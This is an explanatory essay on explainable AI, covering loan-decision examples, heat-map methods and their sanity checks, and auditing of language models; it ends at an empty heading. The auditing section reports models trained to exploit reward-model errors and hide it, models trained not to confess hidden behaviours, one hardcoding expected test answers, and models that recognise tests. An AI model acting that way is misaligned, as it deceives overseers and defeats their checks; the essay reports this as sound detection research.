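# Why and when AI systems need to be explainable, and how the need changes with capability

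## What it means to explain an AI system, and why people ask for it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) trace the demand for such explanations to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a large explanation component. The field's name came much later and is usually credited to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. By then machine learning had largely replaced hand-written rules, and when a model learns its rules from data, its makers have no list of reasons to consult.

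Engineers, lawmakers and members of the public want different things when they ask for an explanation of an AI system. They also disagree about whether the need for explanations will fade as AI systems become better than the people they assist or replace.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If the model returns a low score and the bank refuses the loan, at least four people may ask why.

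The model's developer wants to know whether it has a fault and where to look for it. The loan officer can overrule the model's score and has to decide whether to do so in this case. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, or whether there are grounds to get the refusal reversed. The regulator cares less about this one applicant than about whether the bank's refusals as a whole comply with the law. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) makes much the same division in general terms: developers debug, decision-makers need appropriate trust, affected people seek recourse or contest the outcome, and regulators audit.

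An explanation that helps one of these people may be useless to another. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the manoeuvre was meant to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. In lending, explanations tend to serve developers, since banks use explanation methods mainly to improve their models, according to Górski (2026) in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. The paper also reports that lawyers who saw the output of such methods, in the form of text with the influential fragments marked, were unsure what to make of it.

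The bank also has its own interest in explanations. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) counts deployers, the organisations that use a system, as a separate class of stakeholder. The first purpose that Martens and colleagues list is to increase acceptance of the system. Unlike the other purposes, this one can be achieved by an explanation that isn't true. Gilpin and colleagues warn that research aimed at making people trust a system can succeed even when the system doesn't deserve their trust.

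### Interpretable models, opaque systems and explanations after the fact

Suppose first that the bank's model is a points table. An applicant gets one point for every $1,000 of yearly income and loses ten for every late payment in the past two years, and the bank lends at 40 points or more. Someone who earns $52,000 and has paid late twice gets 52 − 20 = 32 points, so the bank refuses the loan. This model is interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict version of this test, in which a person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters in reasonable time.

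Real credit scores can be quite close to this. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive. Logistic regression also adds up weighted facts about the applicant,

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact and each w its weight. The difference is that the method learns the weights from past loans, and then converts the sum into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Size can spoil the advantage. A linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so Lipton declines to call any family of models interpretable as such.

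If the bank replaces the points table with a large neural network, its engineers can still print every number in it, but they can't tell from the printout why this applicant scored low. Each fact passes through many layers of calculation, and its effect depends on all the other facts. The network is opaque, meaning that people can inspect its calculations but can't tell from them why it gave one output and not another. Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy, because the applicant still wouldn't know the reason for the low score if the bank published the whole network.

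The bank can instead offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has given its output. Górski describes several kinds. A feature-importance method assigns each fact a share in the result, so that an age of 55 might account for 40 per cent of a rejection. A surrogate method, such as LIME, builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the one being explained, and people read the simpler model instead. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

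There is rarely only one such account, even for a fully transparent model. On the points table, the applicant with 32 points would have got the loan with one fewer late payment (42 points) or with $8,000 more income (40 points). Both statements are true, and somebody has to choose which one goes into the letter. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have qualified with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that she would also have qualified if she were a man.

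Every statement in that letter is correct, but often an explanation does not match the model at all. A faithful explanation gives what actually produced the output, not merely a plausible story. Martens and colleagues describe a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who took the advice and stayed longer in a job would gain nothing. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, observe that an explanation that simplifies an opaque model necessarily differs from the way the model operates. The explanation may also be unstable. SHAP, a widely used feature-importance method, can return two different sets of important facts for the same refusal when its approximate version starts from different random numbers. The recipient may not notice these faults. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people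 are satisfied with empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model is faulty. In an example from Gilpin and colleagues, a heat map laid over a cancer scan highlights the name of the hospital printed on the image. The map is faithful because the model does rely on the name, and it is useful because it exposes that fault.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that these difficulties are a reason to stop trying to explain opaque models when the stakes are high, and to build interpretable ones from the start. Gilpin and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable, other things being equal, but hold that such models are not sufficient for some applications, such as self-driving cars. Rudin's advice looks practical for a credit score built on a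 few dozen financial facts, but it is much harder to apply to a system that processes documents or images.

### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The points table produced the score of 32, but the bank refused the loan by setting its cutoff at 40. An explanation of the output shows how the table arrived at 32, while a justification of the decision gives reasons why refusing was acceptable. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a justification explains why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. Martens and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two questions an applicant might ask. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is about the model, while "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is about the applicant's life, and a model that relies on convenient proxies may not contain the answer to the second question.

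Górski thinks that consumers mostly need the justification. People ask a judge for the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not for a record of the neurons that fired during deliberation. In Górski's view, a bank should give a refused borrower the equivalent. Disclosing weights and formulas formally satisfies a transparency rule but gives the borrower nothing to act on.

A decision can have either an explanation or a justification without the other. A faithful explanation might show that the model marked the applicant down for being a woman, which would not justify the decision. A bank might justify a refusal by pointing to debts above the limit in its lending policy, without explaining how the network works. But a justification written afterwards, without regard to what moved the model, can also hide the real reason. In an example from the philosopher Boris Babic, a judge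 denies parole, and the court clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The statement fits the data but has nothing to do with the judge's reason. So an applicant who receives a good justification can still use a faithful explanation to check that the stated grounds were the real ones. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) sensibly proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced or settled the output.

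Writers also use "justification" in a wider sense. For Huang and Grote, it means showing that using the model at all is defensible for everyone it might score, and they hold developers and institutions responsible for showing this. They distinguish it from two needs that concern a single decision: recourse, which helps the applicant do better next time, and contestation, which aims to get the past decision revoked. The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) similarly distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation built and ran its system responsibly, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a specific result. The regulator in the loan case mostly wants process-based explanations. These will not tell the applicant whether this refusal was one of the model's mistakes, since even a model with an excellent record makes some.

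### When a task calls for explanation

People use many automated systems without asking for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They consider explanation unnecessary if either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system thoroughly enough in real use, to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. An ad server meets the first condition because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm, but collision avoidance can meet only the second, because an error can kill hundreds of people.

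They argue that explanation becomes necessary when people have formulated the problem incompletely. Machine learning needs a goal that a computer can score. If the score captures everything people care about, people can use it to measure and improve the system, and explanations add little. But people often care about something nobody has managed to specify fully, such as fairness or safety on every road. No test can then show that the system meets the whole goal, but people can examine its reasoning and judge whether it is sound with respect to the unspecified part. Lipton reaches nearly the same conclusion from a different starting point, arguing that the demand for interpretability arises when performance on a test set fails to match the real consequences of using the model.

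Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position, to use Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, may be very uncertain, but engineers can put a number on the error and reason about it formally. An incomplete problem contains errors of unknown size in unknown places. The two authors list five situations where this happens:

- In science the aim is knowledge, which nobody can fully specify in advance as a target.
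- In safety, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and there may be biases that nobody has thought of yet.
- A system may pursue a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical model optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the treatment.
- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, with no agreed rate of exchange between them.

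The lending model fits this description well. The bank can test whether the model predicts repayment by counting defaults among the loans it grants. It cannot test fairness in the same way, because nobody can list all the ways an innocent-looking fact might stand in for race or sex. Whether the condition holds depends on the task and its stakes at least as much as on the strength of the system. A post office may use a modest digit reader without explanations, but a bank would still have an unsolved question about fairness even if its model predicted repayment better than every loan officer in the country. Weld and Bansal point out more generally that even perfect performance may not be enough if the performance measure is flawed.

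A system's strength affects the need for explanation only through validation, which consists of a long record of few errors. A stronger system makes fewer errors, but the record can only cover what someone knew how to measure.

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not say how much study is enough, and whether a system has "no significant consequences" depends on who is judging. One misplaced shoe advertisement is trivial, but a pattern of showing well-paid jobs only to men would not be. Their argument also does not establish that explanations work. It identifies a gap, and they call explanation one way among others to make the gap's effects visible. Huang and Grote cite researchers who think that better data preparation, or automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs, catches many failures more efficiently. Doshi-Velez has since become more reserved as well. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and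 justification in partial view AI models* reports that at a 2022 panel, she and Babic agreed that people currently place too much value on mechanistic explanations. Babic pointed out that patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how they work because they rely on drug regulation.

### A proposal in three stages

Doshi-Velez and Kim tie the need for explanation to the problem, but an influential proposal from the same period, in the introduction to *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017), ties it to how good the system is. The paper, which presents a method for highlighting the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, says that explanations are useful at three stages in the development of AI, with a different goal at each.

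When AI is significantly weaker than people and not yet reliable enough to deploy, the goal of explanation is to identify how it fails, so that researchers can focus on the most promising places. An example is visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. When AI is on a par with people and reliable enough to deploy, as in image classification on a set of categories with sufficient training data, the goal is to give users appropriate trust and confidence in it. When AI is significantly stronger than people, as in chess or Go, the goal is machine teaching, in which the machine teaches people to make better decisions themselves.

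The scheme is attractive because it specifies who receives the explanation and what they do with it, but the paper offers it only as motivation, in a single paragraph. The paper's experiments with people test narrower questions, such as whether untrained users can tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both give the same answers. None of the experiments follows a system from one stage to the next.

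The scheme depends on two assumptions. The first is that each system has a single level of capability, which did little harm in 2017, when the scheme's examples were systems built for one task, such as playing Go. The second is that nobody relies on a system before it is reliable, so only its researchers need explanations while it is weak. But organisations have relied on systems before they were reliable. Górski describes the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and officials deferred to the results because a computer had produced them.

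The scheme also omits the refused applicant and the regulator, since its recipients are researchers, users and learners. Selvaraju and colleagues do not claim that other purposes disappear, and they may be naming only the main use of explanations at each stage. The omission matters if someone uses the scheme to guide policy, for example to argue that explanation requirements can wait until systems are stronger.

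### Capability relative to people, task by task

A single level of capability can't describe a general-purpose language model. People deciding whether to use a system need to know its relative capability, which is how well it does a given task compared with the people who would otherwise do it. The same system can be far better than those people at one task and worse at the next. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that the term suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do.

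Mathematics offers an example of a specialist learning from an AI, a situation that Selvaraju and colleagues reserved for chess and Go. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Moshkovitz had spent several weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof that OpenAI's AI had found. She had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which was a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

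AI models still fail at some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies, of the kind that now produce breakthroughs in mathematics and programming, on 544 such tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. A bank's model could therefore check a contract's arithmetic better than the loan officer does but misread a figure on a photographed payslip.

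Models' judgement can lag too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference in 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated human figure is 77 per cent.

Within a single subject, AI can be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published in August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that language models had just solved major open problems but did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced far more results. Gowers expected the remark to date quickly, and OpenAI's much larger release that October has already weakened the inference. AI can also catch up with people quickly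 in other areas. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026. By September, R&D World reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, in a run with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

Even on one task, average performance can mislead. Weld and Bansal point out that a system may make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make some that no person would. Lipton argues that if a model errs on cases that people get right, there may always be something to gain from keeping a person in charge of it. A lending model that makes fewer mistakes than loan officers on average, but occasionally refuses someone any of them would have accepted, is hard to rank as simply weaker than, equal to or stronger than they are.

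With capability understood in this way, the three stages become a testable hypothesis about tasks. It implies that explanations for finding faults should matter less once a system surpasses people at a task, that explanations for building appropriate trust should matter most around parity, and that explanations for teaching people should matter most beyond it. If a model predicts repayment far better than any loan officer, for example, explaining it should mainly help the officers lend better. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness argument implies that the developer, the applicant and the regulator will still have questions about the model for as long as nobody can specify fair lending completely enough to test for it.

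## Explanations for finding and fixing faults

Developers mostly want explanations so that they can repair their systems. When a system fails, or someone suspects that it will, a developer obtains explanations of some outputs and looks for a cause that should not be there, such as a hospital's name printed on a scan. The developer then changes the training data or the model, tests whether the fault is gone, and repeats the process if it is not. An explanation is useful here if it leads the developer to the true cause sooner than testing alone would.

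### A heat map and a biased training set

Grad-CAM, the method Selvaraju and colleagues introduced alongside their three-stage proposal, explains the outputs of convolutional networks. These networks process an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where in the image it responded and how strongly. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of detectors, which respond to complex patterns such as object parts and whose maps still record where those patterns are. In VGG-16, an image network widely used at the time, each of these maps has 14 × 14 cells.

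Suppose the network gives an image the score yᶜ for class c, say "nurse". Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map Aᵏ matters to that score. For every cell it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly, and it averages the gradients over all Z cells of the map:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

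Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Suppose there are only two maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and lights up. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which Selvaraju and colleagues set to zero because negative cells probably belong to other classes. The grid is then stretched over the image to make a heat map, which shows where the evidence for "nurse" was, but not which features of that place counted.

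To show how the method can be used, the researchers trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well in validation but scored only 82 per cent when tested for generalisation. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

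People cite this experiment because it covers the whole process of finding and fixing a fault, but it has no comparison group. A developer who sorted the network's errors by sex would have found the same pattern without a heat map, but they would first have had to think of sorting by sex, and the heat map supplied that idea.

### The pneumonia model

In an older medical case, researchers found a fault they weren't looking for. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.)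 Another method learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Using a model that had learned this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that kept them alive. Ordinary accuracy testing could not have exposed this fault. The patients in the test set had received the same treatment, so a rule that treated asthma as a sign of low risk predicted their outcomes well.

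The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else needed removing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, which could lead a network to recommend sending them home as well. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern as a single weight that anyone could correct.

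Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of interpretable model. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus terms for a few pairs of facts:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and each term f can be shown to a doctor as a graph. On data from 14,199 patients, the model had 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), an opaque method. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could correct this by deleting the term or redrawing its graph. In the other graphs, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, and they suspected the same cause.

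The doctors could find the fault without already suspecting it, because they could read every term in the model and each one had a medical name. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of review, since it covers one image at a time. But the corrected model rested on medical judgement, because nobody had data on asthma patients whom hospitals had sent home, and collecting them would have been unethical. As another repair, Weld and Bansal suggest adding the missing fact, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retraining the model.

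Some researchers have tried to get the same readability for images. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, describes concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on concepts that experts have named. In one study, predictions of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays improved significantly after experts edited them. But experts have to choose the concepts beforehand, and these concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks.

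### Testing the heat maps themselves

For most image networks, developers have only post-hoc methods, and a heat map can look convincing without being faithful to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested their heat-map method, Grad-CAM, by covering patches of an image and measuring how much the network's score changed. Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.254, but an older method, Guided Backpropagation, did worse, at 0.168. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two maps to produce a sharper one, had the highest correlation, at 0.261.

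In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when the network loses what it has learned. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

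Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their heat maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network or its training data. So the variant that did best in the patch test could not help anyone debug a network. Other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, which sums gradients as the image fades in from a blank, the bird was still visible in the heat map after several rounds of randomisation, but the map's correlation with the original, taking sign into account, had dropped to zero almost at once.

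If a method passes these checks, its explanations depend on the network, but people may still be unable to use them to find a fault. The only way to know is to plant a fault and test whether people can find it.

### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The heat maps highlighted the background, but they were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked nearly the same as when its label was correct, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

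They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each one. For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but they rejected this model less firmly than those with other faults. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, and the testers judged it overwhelmingly by its predictions, which were plainly wrong. The researchers caution that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. Testers who can't recognise a wrong prediction need some other sign that the model is faulty.

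These testers saw the suspicious background in every picture. Real developers often don't know which signal to suspect, or whether their pictures contain it. A hip-fracture detector, for example, turned out to rely on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation with hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They made networks depend on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed the dependence by adding the signal to images that lacked it. This switched more than 85 per cent of a faulty network's answers to the class associated with the signal, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of a sound network's.

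The heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes if the developer looked at images that contained them. An image without a tag has nothing to highlight. The heat maps of faulty and sound networks still differed somewhat on such images, but a developer who has only the faulty network cannot compare them. No method reliably revealed the blur. The heat maps also falsely highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it.

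Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, or the training images that had most influenced the result, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how far a network depends on a concept the user has specified. The median ratings were:

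| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, though heat maps and TCAV made people more hesitant, lowering the median from 4 to 3. The only group to reject it had both a warning and TCAV, and TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to look for one.

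### Finding faults without explanations

The researchers could tell that their own networks were faulty without using explanations. They showed the bird-and-dog network pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, and it sorted them into "bird" and "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy. A similar test is to add a hospital tag to an X-ray and count the changed answers. Such tests separate the suspect signal from the right answer and record which one the network follows. They give a number rather than a picture that someone must interpret, and they work as well for blur as for a tag.

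It still requires somebody to suspect the signal. Tests on shifted data, such as images from a different hospital or a set with a different mix of people, require less foresight, because a drop in accuracy reveals that something is wrong even if nobody has guessed what. The fault in the doctor-and-nurse network showed up this way, when its accuracy fell to 82 per cent. A heat map of the failed images can then suggest a cause, which a further test can confirm. For faults that show up in test scores, explanations save time but are rarely indispensable. The asthma rule was a different kind of fault, because no available data would have made the score drop.

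### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

A fault in a language model may be a tendency that appears in only some conversations, which makes it harder to detect from a score. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a tendency in a version of the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 and challenged teams of researchers to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's training text included an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed,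 an auditor had to discover the motive behind all the odd behaviour, which was to exploit known errors in reward models' scoring.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any method of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied" on that access, and Anthropic's summary of their research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), adds that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the behaviour back to the data.

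Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to read the motive from the model itself. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Their method trains one copy of the model, V, to describe an activation h in words, and a second copy, R, to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error,

L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

so a description that leaves out something important scores badly. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require a description to be true, however, and the descriptions often contain invented details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over many words of the text and check them by other means.

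AI agents carried out the audit, because a human team can do such an audit only once. With the descriptions but no training data, the agents uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. Agents that could search the early training text did well without the descriptions, because a search for "reward model" or a similar term turned up the invented study almost immediately.

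One planted objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, with ten guesses allowed. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model, by using a second AI to write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest targets, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

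Often the investigator had good evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool reported internal features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. The people looking at heat maps of dogs had a similar difficulty. The investigator here was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better.

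Results improve sharply when the investigator knows where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six runs, across two families of models, the top-ranked internal feature corresponded to the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. But the ranking was made by comparing transcripts that displayed the objective with others that didn't, so somebody must already have noticed the behaviour.

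### A fault that nobody planted

Early pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one such prompt the user mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to trigger the Russian answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still answered in Russian when they replaced vodka with champagne, and that the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language the model eventually used well before it wrote a word of it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

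The model seemed to have learned to guess the user's native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. In the best case, as here, an explanation suggests a cause that a search can confirm. However, their case study relies on finding those examples, not on a comparison with a model retrained without them.

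The descriptions need careful reading. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the reported answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported the simpler account that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result.

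To study how often such tools help with ordinary faults, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent find odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then edit the prompts to see what made it go away. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11, giving 9 as the maximum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused it. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

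Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read activations would help another AI predict which edits matter. None of the three tools they tried, including the one that describes activations in words, helped more than reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they stated this only 0.6 per cent of the time. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the description method, so they had no reason to want it to fail.

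The two findings are compatible because they concern different causes. Editing a prompt shows which words trigger a behaviour, which may be all a user needs to avoid it. Swapping vodka for champagne could rule out one trigger, but it could not identify the badly translated training examples that the developer needs to know about to repair the model at its source. However, the evidence for reading internals is a few successful diagnoses, while the null result comes from a systematic test.

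### What changes as systems get stronger

The doctor-and-nurse network made 18 mistakes in every 100 images. A developer could collect dozens of them in an afternoon and look for what they had in common. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 will probably not appear in a thousand tests, and if it does, the developer has only one example to guess the pattern from. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less informative.

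Some of the mistakes that remain may also be ones that, as Weld and Bansal point out, no person would make, so a tester who imagines how a person might fail won't think of them. Once the system is better at the task than the tester, the tester may not recognise wrong answers, which were the cue the 54 quality testers mostly relied on. The cause of a mistake may also be harder to trace. Anthropic notes that the training data behind a bad tendency could be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

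Greater accuracy can be a reason for worry. In the pneumonia project, the neural networks were more accurate than the readable rules, which suggested that the networks had learned patterns missing from the rules. Nobody could check whether those patterns were safe to act on.

More capable AI also helps people look for faults. AI agents now carry out searches that once took teams of researchers. A more capable model is also not necessarily harder to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of Opus 4.6 did better than their descriptions of two smaller models on four of five tests, though differences in training make the comparison uncertain.

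The three-stage proposal assigns fault-finding to the stage when systems are weaker than people. Weak systems do have more faults, but tests expose most of them. Developers of strong systems more often lack a hypothesis to test, so an explanation that supplied one would be more useful there. So far, explanations have done this best when someone could read the whole model, as with the 56 terms of the pneumonia model. They have been much less dependable for the opaque systems that are now the strongest.

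## Explanations for deciding when to follow an AI system

A loan officer must decide for each application whether to follow a model's score and, unlike a developer, can't change the model to fix a fault. If the officer would have made the same decision anyway, an explanation usually changes nothing. When the officer and the model disagree, an explanation helps only if it shows which of them is wrong. An explanation that makes the model more convincing whether it is right or wrong will improve some decisions and make others worse.

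Researchers call it overreliance when a person follows a system that is wrong, and underreliance when a person rejects a system that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. They say that a person and an AI achieve augmentation if they do better together than the person would alone, and synergy if they do better than either would alone. If the bank's officers decide better with the model than without it, but worse than the model would by itself, keeping them in the decision makes it less accurate than leaving it to the model. The bank then needs a reason other than accuracy to keep them, such as a law that requires a person to decide.

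### Settling a disagreement

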